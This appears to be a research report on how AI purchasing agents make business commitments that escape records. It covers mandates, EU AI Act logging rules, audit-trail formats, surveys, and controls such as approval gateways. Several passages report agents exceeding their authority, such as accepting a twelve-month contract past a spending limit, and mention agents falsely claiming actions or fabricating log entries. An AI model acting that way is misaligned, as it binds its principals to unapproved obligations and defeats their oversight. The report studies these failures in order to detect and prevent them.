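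Companies will probably have to handle several formats for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three payment companies are working to connect their systems. Until they succeed, a company whose agents buy from twenty suppliers may have mandates from one, card tokens from another and emails from the rest.

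### Records that share no task

In Fortune in August 2026, Luitel criticised the lack of any link between different companies' records of the same task, with the disputed shirt as the main example. Luitel encountered a similar problem in doctoral research on data breaches, where an organisation's history became fragmented whenever its identifier changed between records.

Luitel proposes that the agent's provider save the user's original words and turn them into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. In the shirt example, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching and forbid the agent to buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user approves the limits, and the provider signs a record linking the account, the agent and the task. Every request then includes a random task reference, which each company logs. The retailer checks the limits at checkout and refuses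 the order. An investigator can compare the limits with the saved words to see whether the provider translated the request wrongly.

AP2's hash ties a payment to a checkout, and its open mandates carry limits that the merchant can check. But the hash doesn't cover a conversation in which the user said not to buy. Luitel also objects that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

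The proposal would settle most disputes over a single order, provided that the retailer refuses requests without a valid record. If the retailer still accepts an ordinary login, an agent could place the order without one. Disputes over longer contracts are harder to settle because Luitel wants the task reference to be short-lived, so that companies can't use it to track people between services. A twelve-month contract would outlast the reference, so the buyer would need to copy the reference into its contract register to check next year's renewal invoice against it.

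### Promises that no mandate covers

All of these payment schemes depend on a purchase. A closed Payment Mandate under AP2 must state a payee, an amount and a means of payment. Many business promises have none of these when an agent makes them.

Suppose the $900 supplier's terms include an exclusivity clause that bars the company from buying from anyone else for two years, and the agent replies "happy to go ahead on those terms". The monthly payment is the same with or without the clause, so a mandate for $900 passes every check. The clause could cost the company far more than the service if a competitor later offers half the price. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, is even harder to express as a payment because it may cost nothing or millions, and neither side knows which when the agent accepts it.

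Mandates also mainly protect the buyer in a sale. The office-shop agents caused much of their trouble as sellers, by offering refunds and store credit in chat. A buyer's mandate would not have recorded or limited the $50,000 of credit that one of them sold for $1,000.

AP2's general model could extend to such promises. A user approves limits, an agent presents proof of them, and the other party returns a receipt. None of these steps requires money, and AP2 suggests that the model "could be applied more generally in the future".

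Some individual drafts on the IETF's site cover more than payments. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), which is unrelated to the AAP draft on cancellations, would add information about the task and any required human oversight to ordinary access tokens. IETF's *APS* (2026) proposes signed receipts for agents' actions in general, and delegation chains in which no agent can pass on more authority than it has, whether in spending, time or the reversibility of its actions. It also reports separately whether a signature is valid, whether the signer had authority, and whether the signed statement is true. That separation would be useful in a contract dispute, where a signature may be valid even though nobody authorised the promise.

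These drafts could help a company show that its agent had permission to send an email, but they don't appear to offer standard fields for what the email promised. A mandate for commitments would need at least the counterparty, the kind of obligation, its start and end dates, any cap on its cost, a hash of the exact text and the name of the approver. Lawyers might describe the same kind of obligation in a dozen ways, which makes that field much harder to standardise than a price.

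The counterparty would also have to ask for the mandate. AP2 works because a merchant that follows it must have a Checkout Mandate before completing the sale. No rule requires a supplier to ask for a mandate before relying on an email. A large buyer could write such a rule into its purchasing terms. Even if a supplier ignored the rule, having been notified of it would weaken the supplier's later claim of apparent authority.

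### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity and permission in February 2026, asking how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect that authority to a person, and how to produce records that others can verify. According to Luitel, NIST was still reviewing the public comments in late August.

According to Luitel, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would have NIST choose existing protocols or write new standards for proving that an agent's authority came from its user and for logging the agent's actions in a form that an auditor could check. Agents with access to users' accounts would generally have to record their actions in real time. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects one company's records to another's.

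The first phase of NIST's plan covers agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, although NIST may consider public-facing agents later. The first phase would therefore cover a company's purchasing agent when it uses the company's own order system, but not the unknown agent that manages a supplier's inbox.

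## Logging rules and standards, and what organisations report doing

Companies can choose whether to give an agent a signed mandate or a token that names it, but the European Union will require logs for some AI systems. This requirement doesn't start until December 2027, and it doesn't cover most agents that buy supplies or deal with customers. The operators of those agents choose their own log format. The formats that developers have proposed mostly record that an agent sent a message, not what its operator owes as a result.

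### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or change substantially, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which is the operator in most of the examples so far.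 A company that builds its own purchasing agent would be both provider and deployer.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. *Record Keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, says there is no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems.

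Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

Providers only have to keep logs under their control. If a company runs a vendor's agent on its own servers, the vendor may have no logs to keep. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the company may have none, so it should agree in the contract on how to get copies.

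If these rules applied to the $10,800 contract, an operator that kept its log for only the minimum period could delete its record of the acceptance halfway through the contract's term.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The EU postponed both dates in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started.

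| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. Much of the advice vendors published in the first half of 2026 therefore gives a deadline that no longer applies.

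### Why many business agents fall outside

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III. An agent that orders office supplies or negotiates with a software vendor falls under none of these. An agent that checks a supplier's finances would normally not be high-risk either, because the credit category covers people, not companies.

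The amount of money at stake doesn't affect whether a system is classed as high-risk. An agent could sign a $10 million supply contract without being high-risk, while a program that ranks applicants for a weekend café job probably would be.

Mona, the agent that ran Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, chose the staff and dealt with suppliers. Because it chose staff, a similar agent in December 2027 could well count as high-risk. The logging duty would then apply to the whole agent, including its dealings with suppliers. But the log would need only the events relevant to Article 12's three purposes, and "risk" in this part of the Act means risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Ten separate orders of disposable cups in 48 hours pose no such risk, so the operator could comply fully without having a list of what the café owed.

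Companies outside the Act still have to keep accounts and tax records, whether a person or a program made the purchase. Those records tend to start with an invoice or a payment, so they would show the $900 a month but not a promise to hold a price until March.

### What an Internet-Draft is

The Act doesn't prescribe a log format, and several developers have proposed their own. Two of these proposals, like several of the identity proposals described earlier, are individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit such a draft, although its formal layout and presence on the IETF's website make it look official. According to the standard notice on its first page, it should be cited only as "work in progress". It becomes an IETF standard only if the IETF adopts it, reviews it and reaches broad agreement on it.

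*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the more detailed of the two formats. Raza Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, published version 01 on 19 August 2026. On the cover, Sharif gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual document with no assigned stream and no responsible director.

The other proposal is the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (*AIVS*; Stone, 2026). Despite its name, it is also an individual submission. Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI published it in March 2026, so it lapsed in September under the IETF's six-month limit unless he has renewed it.

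Sharif presents Agent Audit Trail partly as a way to comply with the AI Act, but the draft gets the Act wrong in several places. It gives August 2026 as the start date, although the Omnibus had changed that three weeks earlier. It claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the article contains no such rule. It also treats the requirement to record the period of each use as general, when it applies only to remote biometric identification. A company could still find the format useful, but a vendor's claim to follow it isn't proof of compliance with the Act.

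### The $10,800 email in Agent Audit Trail

Every record in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. For the email that accepted a twelve-month contract, they might look like this, with invented values, shortened hashes and notes on the right:

```
record_id         7b1c...
timestamp         2026-09-21T14:02:07Z
agent_id          urn:agent:purchasing-7.buyer.example
agent_version     1.4.0
session_id        c40e...              the run this record belongs to
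action_type       tool_call
action_detail     tool_name: send_email
                  parameters_hash: 5d20...   hash of recipient and text
outcome           success
trust_level       L1                   agent vouches for its own identity
parent_record_id  2af9...              the previous record
prev_hash         e402...              hash of the previous record
record_phase      post_execution       written after the email went out
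```

This is a good record of which agent sent an email and when, and a hash chain links the records. But the recipient and the text appear only as a hash, because Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log to protect privacy. An operator that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system and link it to the record by number.

If that separate copy disappears, the hash is of limited use. Suppose the supplier produces the email and the company wants to check it against the log. The company would need more than the email's text, because the hash covers everything the agent passed to the email tool. It would have to reproduce all of that exactly, including the order of the fields.

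The check against the $5,000 limit could have its own record, of the type "decision", with the value "approve" and a reference to the spending rule. The format has no field for the amount checked. An investigator would see a purchase that looked properly authorised under a valid rule, but not that the check had mistakenly used $900 instead of $10,800.

A manager's approval is also awkward to record. One record type covers passing a decision to a person, and an optional field covers a person who intervened in the agent's action or overrode it, but neither is designed for a manager who looked at the contract and agreed to it.

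Version 01 added the last field, "record_phase", to show whether the software wrote the record before or after the act. Sharif explains that a log could fully comply with the first version without providing any evidence that a policy check had ever stopped anything. The new version requires high-risk systems to write one record before any message or payment and another after it. Other systems need an earlier record only for refusals and referrals to a person. A purchasing agent is rarely high-risk, so it could follow the format and log its acceptance of an offer only after sending it, and a crash in between could lose the entry.

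The format also lets agents with unverified identities, like the one in the example, write their own records. Sharif recommends a separate recorder for agents with stronger credentials.

### The same email in AIVS

AIVS has eleven fields in each row and keeps the text:

```
id            3
session_id    sess-0417
action_type   tool_call
tool_name     email.send
inputs_json   to: sales@supplier.example
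              text: "We accept for twelve months."
outputs_json  accepted by mail server
cost_cents    0
error         (empty)
timestamp     1789999327.31
prev_hash     e402...
row_hash      91d4...
```

An investigator could read the terms straight from this row, which is an advantage over Sharif's format. But AIVS doesn't protect the text. The row's hash covers its number, session, action type, tool, cost and time, and the previous hash, but not the inputs or outputs. Somebody could change "twelve months" to "one month" and the chain would still verify. A signature wouldn't reveal the change either, because it covers only a value computed from the row hashes.

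Stone explains that leaving out the outputs lets software shorten long ones without breaking the chain. That reason doesn't apply to inputs, which the software could redact before hashing them. Including the inputs would be a small change, and without it the format can't protect the words that matter most in a contract dispute.

The operator sends an auditor both the log and the program for checking it, so the auditor needs only Python, a common programming language. However, an auditor who runs that program is trusting code from the party under audit. A careful auditor would write their own program or download a separate copy.

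Stone lists "completeness" among the properties AIVS proves, but means only that nobody has inserted or deleted rows. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain.

### No field for an obligation

The table compares the two formats with what a contract register would need to know about the email.

| Needed for the register | Agent Audit Trail | AIVS |
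|---|---|---|
| That an email went out | Yes | Yes |
| Which agent sent it | "agent_id" | No field in the row; a session number and, optionally, a signing key |
| Counterparty | No field; the address is inside a hash | No field; the address is in the inputs |
| Obligation | No field; the text is inside a hash | No field; the text is in the inputs, unprotected |
| Total value ($10,800) | No field | No field |
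| Term (twelve months) | No field | No field; the words are in the inputs |
| Approval | A reference to an automatic rule; no field for a person's simple consent | No field |

Both formats have a cost field, which a reader could mistake for the value of the contract. In AIVS, the field records the cost of the action itself. Sending an email is free, so the row for an emailed $10,800 commitment shows zero. In Agent Audit Trail, the field is an optional estimate, with a suggested breakdown into computing, calls to other programs and model usage.

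Agent Audit Trail allows extra entries in "action_detail", and its hash chain would protect them, so an operator could add missing fields such as the supplier's name, total value, end date and approver. Other companies would probably choose different names for the same fields, so their software couldn't read each other's records without translation. The format also doesn't help to work out the values to record. For example, a person or program would have to calculate a total of $10,800 from "we accept for twelve months" and an earlier message quoting $900 a month.

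### OpenTelemetry and ISO/IEC 24970

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are a stronger candidate for a common format than either draft, because they come from an established open-source project rather than a single author. But they omit message text by default and have no fields for an approver or a contract's terms.

Stone objects that OpenTelemetry and similar tools give no cryptographic guarantee that a log is complete or unmodified. That is true of OpenTelemetry's conventions, but an operator can combine them with a hash chain. *halo-record*, for instance, can take in OpenTelemetry data and add it to a chain. An operator might sensibly use OpenTelemetry for the technical trace, a chain to protect it, and a separate register for obligations.

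ISO/IEC 24970, which comes from two international standards organisations, covers logging by AI systems. Sharif's draft mistakenly describes it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338. The draft's explanation of how Agent Audit Trail supports life-cycle processes can therefore be disregarded.

Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised European standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding rule. Following an individual Internet-Draft creates no such presumption, however closely its author has matched it to the Act.

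### Guidance and private certification

The Singapore consensus report of 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and should give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts on them.

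This advice is voluntary, but it is more useful for recording commitments than the text of Article 12 alone. An operator that logged every parameter would have a record of the words "we accept for twelve months". Rejected plans could also be useful, since they might show that the agent had considered a monthly contract and decided against it.

The advice is hard to reconcile with Agent Audit Trail, which logs only hashes of parameters and reasoning. An operator could follow both by keeping the full content in the separate system that Sharif allows, but it would have to avoid deleting either set of records before the other.

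The Singapore report also describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 clearly requires automatic logging, but it doesn't mention tampering and requires only as much traceability as is appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying AI agents, apparently goes further and now requires tamper-evident logging while the agent runs. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, described this requirement to Help Net Security and said that insurers are starting to ask about tamper-evident logging too. Kuan plans to offer a witness service that would benefit from such demands, so buyers should check the current text of AIUC-1 before relying on his description.

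### Where the 68% figure comes from

Few companies are legally required to log their agents' actions, so the main evidence on what companies do comes from surveys. The most repeated finding is that 68% of organisations can't tell an AI agent's actions from a person's.

The figure comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association for the security industry. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports 228 responses from IT and security professionals, collected online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software that manages the identities of AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

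The survey asked how clearly organisations could distinguish actions by agents from actions by people, and 32% answered "very clearly". The other 68% includes any respondents who could distinguish the two fairly well.

The wording became stronger as others repeated it:

| Where | Wording | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of Baron's report | Not able to "very clearly" distinguish | 228 |
| Summary of the same report | Cannot "clearly" distinguish | 228 |
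| Press release, 24 March 2026 | Cannot "clearly" distinguish | 228 |
| Article by a vendor's chief executive, 13 April 2026 | "Cannot distinguish" after the fact | "Over 900" |

The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that most organisations have a limited ability to tell AI agents from humans. Zhu's article *Your AI Agents Are Changing State. There's No Audit Trail* (2026), published within three weeks of the press release, reports that they have no such ability and gives a sample roughly four times as large. Zhu runs TierZero AI, which sells agents that keep what the company calls a full forensic trail.

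In the same survey, however, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, although only 25% agreed strongly. Both results could be accurate, since a company might find it hard to spot an agent's actions in a log at a glance but manage to trace one after some investigation. Someone arguing that companies are coping could quote the 69% as fairly as vendors quote the 68%.

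The press release also overstates how many organisations use agents. It reports that 85% use them in production, apparently by subtracting the 15% who said they don't. But 18% of respondents said they used no agents at all, so the true share can't exceed 82%. If those respondents also answered the question about telling actions apart, some of the 68% had no agent actions to tell apart.

The questions about logins are probably the survey's best evidence on attribution, because respondents had to report a fact instead of a judgement. They could give more than one answer, and 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts, 31% had agents that worked under a person's identity, and only 36% gave agents their own identities. Many of these organisations will therefore have logs that name the wrong person or no particular agent, even if their security staff are confident about attribution.

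For sensitive actions, 53% of the surveyed companies required a person's approval or review, while 39% chose the answer "logging and post-action monitoring only". At the 39%, a bad promise would reach a supplier before anyone could stop it, and the log would only help staff find it later.

The 228 respondents weren't a random sample, so the true error could be larger than the margin of about six percentage points for a random sample of that size. People who answer an online survey about the security of AI agents may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

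### Other surveys from 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance published several more surveys on agents in the same few months. On 5 February, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned the study. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reported that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their scope. Zenity, which sells a platform for governing agents, commissioned that survey. Five days later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about, and that 65% of respondents had experienced an incident involving agents in the past year.

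The Alliance openly names the sponsors, Aembit, Strata and Zenity. Their interest affects which questions get asked, though it doesn't make these results false. A company that sells identity software has good reason to pay for questions about identity, but less reason to ask whether customers could solve the problem by giving each agent its own account.

Of these figures, the 53% comes closest to measuring unauthorised commitments, but it probably counts different things. A security team would notice an agent that opened a forbidden folder, but it would have had nothing to report in the $10,800 example, because the agent had permission to send email and passed its spending check.

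*The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (8 September 2026), an article from the market research firm IDC, reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35% can't shut down a rogue agent. Despite the title, both figures are about stopping agents, not recording what they do. The article doesn't give the sample size, survey dates or question wording. IDC's director of content marketing wrote it, and it ends by promoting an IDC research product.

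IDC's figure of 35% is hard to reconcile with Baron's report, in which only 7% said they had no clear way to revoke an agent's access. The two surveys may have reached different people, and the wording may also matter, since a company can have a procedure for cutting off an agent but doubt that it would work in time. In Baron's survey, 10% weren't confident that they could revoke access quickly and another 20% were only slightly confident, for a total of 30%, which is much closer to IDC's figure.

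IDC also cites an unnamed survey in which most organisations couldn't verify what their agents did across business systems, though more than a third had already put agents into finance and accounting. That would be the most relevant result for unrecorded commitments. The history of the 68% figure is a good reason to check the survey, but nobody can do so without its name or questions.

### What the respondents could not know

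None of the published results described here measures the commitments that agents make. The questions are about access, identity, incidents and control, and the respondents in Baron's survey worked in IT and security. A finance manager or company lawyer would be more likely to know if a supplier had presented an unexpected contract.

Even the right respondent could report only the commitments that somebody had found. A company whose agents had made fifty unrecorded promises, none of them yet due, would truthfully answer that it knew of none. A company with better records might have found three and would therefore look worse in the results.

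Researchers could get better evidence from suppliers. They could take a random sample of the agreements that suppliers believed they had made with a company's agents, then ask the company to find its own record of each one and name the agent and the approver. The share of agreements for which the company found a record would directly measure its log's coverage. Suppliers might be reluctant to take part, since the exercise would remind their customers of contracts they could still cancel.

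## Controls that find or prevent unrecorded commitments

Investigators and auditors already use counterparties' records to find deals that people at a company hid or forgot to record. AI agents can leave the same gaps, and their operators can adapt many of the same checks.

### Business messages on private phones

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A firm must keep every message it sends or receives about its "business as such", along with any approval of the message, for at least three years. It must produce the message promptly when the SEC asks.

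In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted breaking this rule. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), employees often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm saved none of it. Senior supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the firm's policies, did the same. JPMorgan companies paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The CFTC (2021) dates the practice to at least July 2015 and notes that the bank's policy prohibited it.

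The CFTC learned from a third party, not from JPMorgan's records, that the bank's traders used texts and WhatsApp. It was investigating some of the bank's trading and had already subpoenaed its communications when the third party supplied the messages. JPMorgan should have included some of them in its answer to the subpoenas. After CFTC staff raised the matter, the bank told them it was aware of widespread and longstanding use of unapproved channels.

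A smaller case, against the broker-dealer JonesTrading, involved messages that look more like commitments. The SEC found that the firm had failed to keep texts about prices, order sizes and the timing of trades, including some that SEC staff had requested in an unrelated investigation and the firm could not produce.

The JPMorgan case led to a long SEC enforcement campaign. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reproduces the SEC's count of 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. The number of firms may be higher than 95, because one action can name several.

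The SEC's current leaders disapprove of the campaign, and the same release criticizes the cases for identifying no direct harm to investors. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off Channel Communications Rules* reports that enforcement has slowed considerably. However, the SEC has refused to soften earlier settlements to match the better terms later firms obtained, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

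The rules may also change. SIFMA (2025), a trade association for securities firms, argued that the settlements had shown how hard it is to comply. ICI, the fund industry's association, called the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's October agenda included a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Corso reported in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026) that by 30 November the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter rules for investment advisers. The existing duties apply until the SEC adopts a change.

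The argument about harm is a reasonable objection to the size of the penalties, but it doesn't show that the missing messages were harmless, because an investigator can't check whether a message hurt anyone if it no longer exists. In 2021 the SEC said JPMorgan's record-keeping failures had delayed SEC staff's access to evidence and in some instances permanently prevented it.

JPMorgan's ban failed because employees could pick up another phone. Telling an agent in its prompt never to accept terms by chat is the same kind of control. But an operator can avoid giving the agent any account or password of its own, which a bank can't do with its traders.

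The comparison has limits. JPMorgan's employees were breaking a written policy, while an agent that replies "happy to go ahead on those terms" usually, judging by its written reasoning, thinks it is doing its job. The penalties were also for failing to keep messages, regardless of content, so the SEC's figures can't be used to tell how many contained a deal.

### Side letters and unrecorded liabilities

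A side letter is a separate agreement that changes the terms of a contract. Suppose a salesperson signs a $100,000 sales contract in December and privately promises that the customer can return everything until June. The accounts department sees only the contract and records $100,000 of revenue, although the company may have to refund all of it.

Side letters have been a common tool in revenue fraud. In 2000 the SEC found that managers at Informix, a database company, had inflated its revenue in the 1990s, partly through side agreements that offered customers refunds and other concessions. The US auditing standard on fraud, AS 2401, suggests that auditors ask customers to confirm their contract terms and the absence of side agreements. The customer is the right party to ask because it has a copy of the promise and needs it to get a refund.

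An agent can create the same mismatch without intending to deceive. The ledger shows a sale, but the agent has promised, in a chat that nobody in accounts reads, to take the goods back.

Auditors also search for debts that a company has left out of its accounts. Because these debts aren't in the ledger, auditors start from other documents, such as records of payments made after the end of the year, unpaid invoices and delivery notes, and check whether the company recorded each debt in the right period. They may also write to suppliers, including those to whom the ledger shows no debt. They send the letters and receive the replies directly, so that nobody at the company can change them.

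These searches mostly find money that is already due. In the $10,800 example, an auditor who arrived after three months would find $2,700 of payments and perhaps one unpaid invoice. The other $8,100 isn't yet a debt for accounting purposes, because the supplier hasn't provided those months of service. If the auditor's letter asked only for the current balance, the supplier could truthfully answer "zero". The operator should also ask its suppliers when each contract ends, how to cancel it, and what else they believe the operator's agent has promised.

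### What financial regulators say about agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US broker-dealers. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA's rules are technologically neutral, so a firm's duties on supervision, communications and record-keeping still apply when it uses AI. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report was the first in its annual series to discuss the risks of agents.

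FINRA warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that long chains of reasoning can make results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and where a person should review them. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

These are suggestions, and FINRA hasn't set a format for agents' records. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), which summarises a later FINRA discussion, concludes that firms remain responsible for what their agents do even without new rules.

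An agent's email to a customer about a trade would almost certainly fall under Rule 17a-4. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompt, the model's reasoning and rejected drafts. In September, *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) still treated the question of when agent activity becomes a record as open. One of the speakers works for Smarsh, which sells archiving software and would gain if more agent activity counted as a record. For a company outside finance, it is practical to keep at least the message, the offer it answered and any approval, since a dispute over the contract would depend on those.

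### Preventing a commitment from leaving unrecorded

Prevention works best if the agent can't send a message or make a payment on its own. In the arrangement below, a gateway sits between the agent and the outside world.

1. The gateway holds the passwords for email, supplier websites and payment accounts. The agent has none of them and has to ask the gateway to act.
2. To accept an offer, the agent fills in a form with the supplier, price, start date, end date, renewal terms and notice period, and attaches its draft reply.
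3. The gateway calculates the most the company could owe, adds its other open commitments, and compares the total with the limit.
4. If the total is too high or the cost has no cap, the gateway holds the draft until an independent approver has read it.
5. The gateway enters the commitment in a register, sends the reply, and adds the result.

The gateway will miss acts that take another route, so the operator has to block or watch those routes too. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend an inventory of every agent in the company, including any that employees have built with simple tools without telling the IT department. An agent missing from the inventory probably isn't behind the gateway either.

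#### Limits on the total obligation

A limit on each payment is easy to program but doesn't restrict long contracts. The gateway should instead calculate the most the company could owe before it can get out of the deal. The table applies a $5,000 limit to invented terms, assuming the company has no other commitments.

| Terms | First payment | Most the company could owe | Gateway's action |
|---|---|---|---|
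| $900 a month for twelve months | $900 | $10,800 | Hold |
| $900 a month, with one month's notice at any time | $900 | $1,800 if it gives notice after the first month | Allow |
| $400 a month for twelve months, then another twelve unless cancelled | $400 | $4,800, or $9,600 if nobody cancels | Hold, or allow with a reminder to cancel |
| A promise to cover the supplier's legal losses | $0 | No fixed maximum | Hold |

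A per-payment limit of $5,000 would allow all four. The limit on the total also has to cover every agent that spends the same budget. If two agents each try to commit $3,000 and both check the budget before either sends its reply, both checks will show $5,000 available and the company will owe $6,000. The gateway can prevent this by reserving the money as soon as the first agent checks, and releasing it if the deal falls through.

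Limits on agents' combined actions are still uncommon in the research on agents' permissions. Surapani and colleagues, who argue for checking permission at each tool call, name them as one of the main unresolved gaps. The arithmetic is simple once somebody has filled in the form, but getting the correct terms into it is difficult, especially if the supplier's cancellation clause is many pages into a PDF.

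The agent might also accept an offer in an ordinary email without using the form. A scanner can check all outgoing mail for acceptances and hold suspicious messages. The gateway can also add a line to routine messages stating that only a numbered purchase order binds the company. This line will help less if the company keeps paying for things its agent bought without a purchase order, because suppliers will reasonably conclude that the company doesn't mean it.

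#### Drafts and approvers

The approver should see the actual email, the offer it answers, and the total the gateway calculated, not the agent's summary. The gateway should attach each approval to a hash of the exact text and require a new approval if the agent changes a word. If nobody responds, the gateway shouldn't send the email.

The record should include refusals as well as approvals. If the approver refuses a twelve-month term and the agent then proposes two six-month terms, a later reader needs both entries to see what happened.

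The approver also needs to be independent, unlike Project Vend's "CEO" agent, which shared a model with the agent it supervised. A different model would help only if it made different mistakes, which the operator can't assume. A person is a safer choice for large commitments, preferably one who won't gain from the deal and doesn't pay the invoices. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend checking this separation of duties across the whole chain of agents.

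The operator can test an approver with planted mistakes. It might add 20 drafts to the queue over several months, each with an error such as a missing end date or a wrong total. If the approver passes 12 of them, its approval is weak evidence that anyone has checked a contract. People who know that some drafts are tests may also read the others more carefully.

#### Telling the other side

A limit that suppliers don't know about does little to stop them from relying on the agent's apparent authority, so the operator should tell them what the agent may agree to. A notice could read: "Our purchasing agent may ask for quotations and place one-off orders. Any contract longer than one month needs a purchase order signed by a named employee." The operator should keep proof that each supplier received the notice.

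This notice leaves out the $5,000 limit because a supplier that knew it might quote $4,950 for something it would otherwise sell for $4,000. The notice does include restrictions on contract length, renewals and indemnities, so the supplier knows when to check with a person without learning how much the company is willing to pay.

### Finding what got through

Some commitments will still get past the gateway, and the operator can look for them by comparing the agent's log with records that the agent doesn't control.

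| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Emails that aren't in the agent's log | Promises in chats and web forms |
| Phone and messaging services | Calls and texts to a supplier | What was in a call, unless somebody recorded it |
| Card and bank statements | Charges with no matching order | Promises that haven't cost anything yet |
| Network records | Visits to a supplier's website at an odd time | Usually the text, because the connection is encrypted |
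| Suppliers' statements | Deals that the supplier expects the company to honour | Promises that the supplier has also forgotten |

For email, a program can match each sent message in the agent's log to the mail server's record by its message number, recipient and time. It then lists the messages that appear in only one of the two, and somebody has to investigate them. A message that appears only on the mail server may have bypassed the log. One that appears only in the log may have failed to send, or the agent may have claimed to send it when it didn't.

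Acciarri and Sullivan suggest that auditors pick one of an agent's transactions at random and try to reconstruct it from start to finish. But an auditor who picks from the company's own records will never pick a transaction that is missing from them, so auditors should choose half of the test cases from suppliers' statements and work back to the agent's log.

The comparison should happen often. Acciarri and Sullivan argue for continuous monitoring because an agent may act differently from one run to the next. A weekly check of email and card payments seems sensible for a purchasing agent, with letters to suppliers every few months.

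### The $10,800 contract in a commitment register

Whatever the operator finds should go into a commitment register, a list of what the organisation has promised, to whom and until when. The contract register that many companies already have could serve, as long as it also accepts promises that aren't formal contracts. If a weekly check found the email that accepted twelve months, the entry might look like this:

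| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counterparty | The supplier |
| Obligation | Buy the service for twelve months at $900 a month |
| Start and end | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 |
| Maximum total | $10,800 |
| Paid and remaining | $0 paid, $10,800 remaining |
| Right to cancel | None found |
| Agent | purchasing-7 |
| Approval | None; the agent compared $900 with its $5,000 limit |
| Evidence | Email of 21 September 2026, with its archive number and hash |
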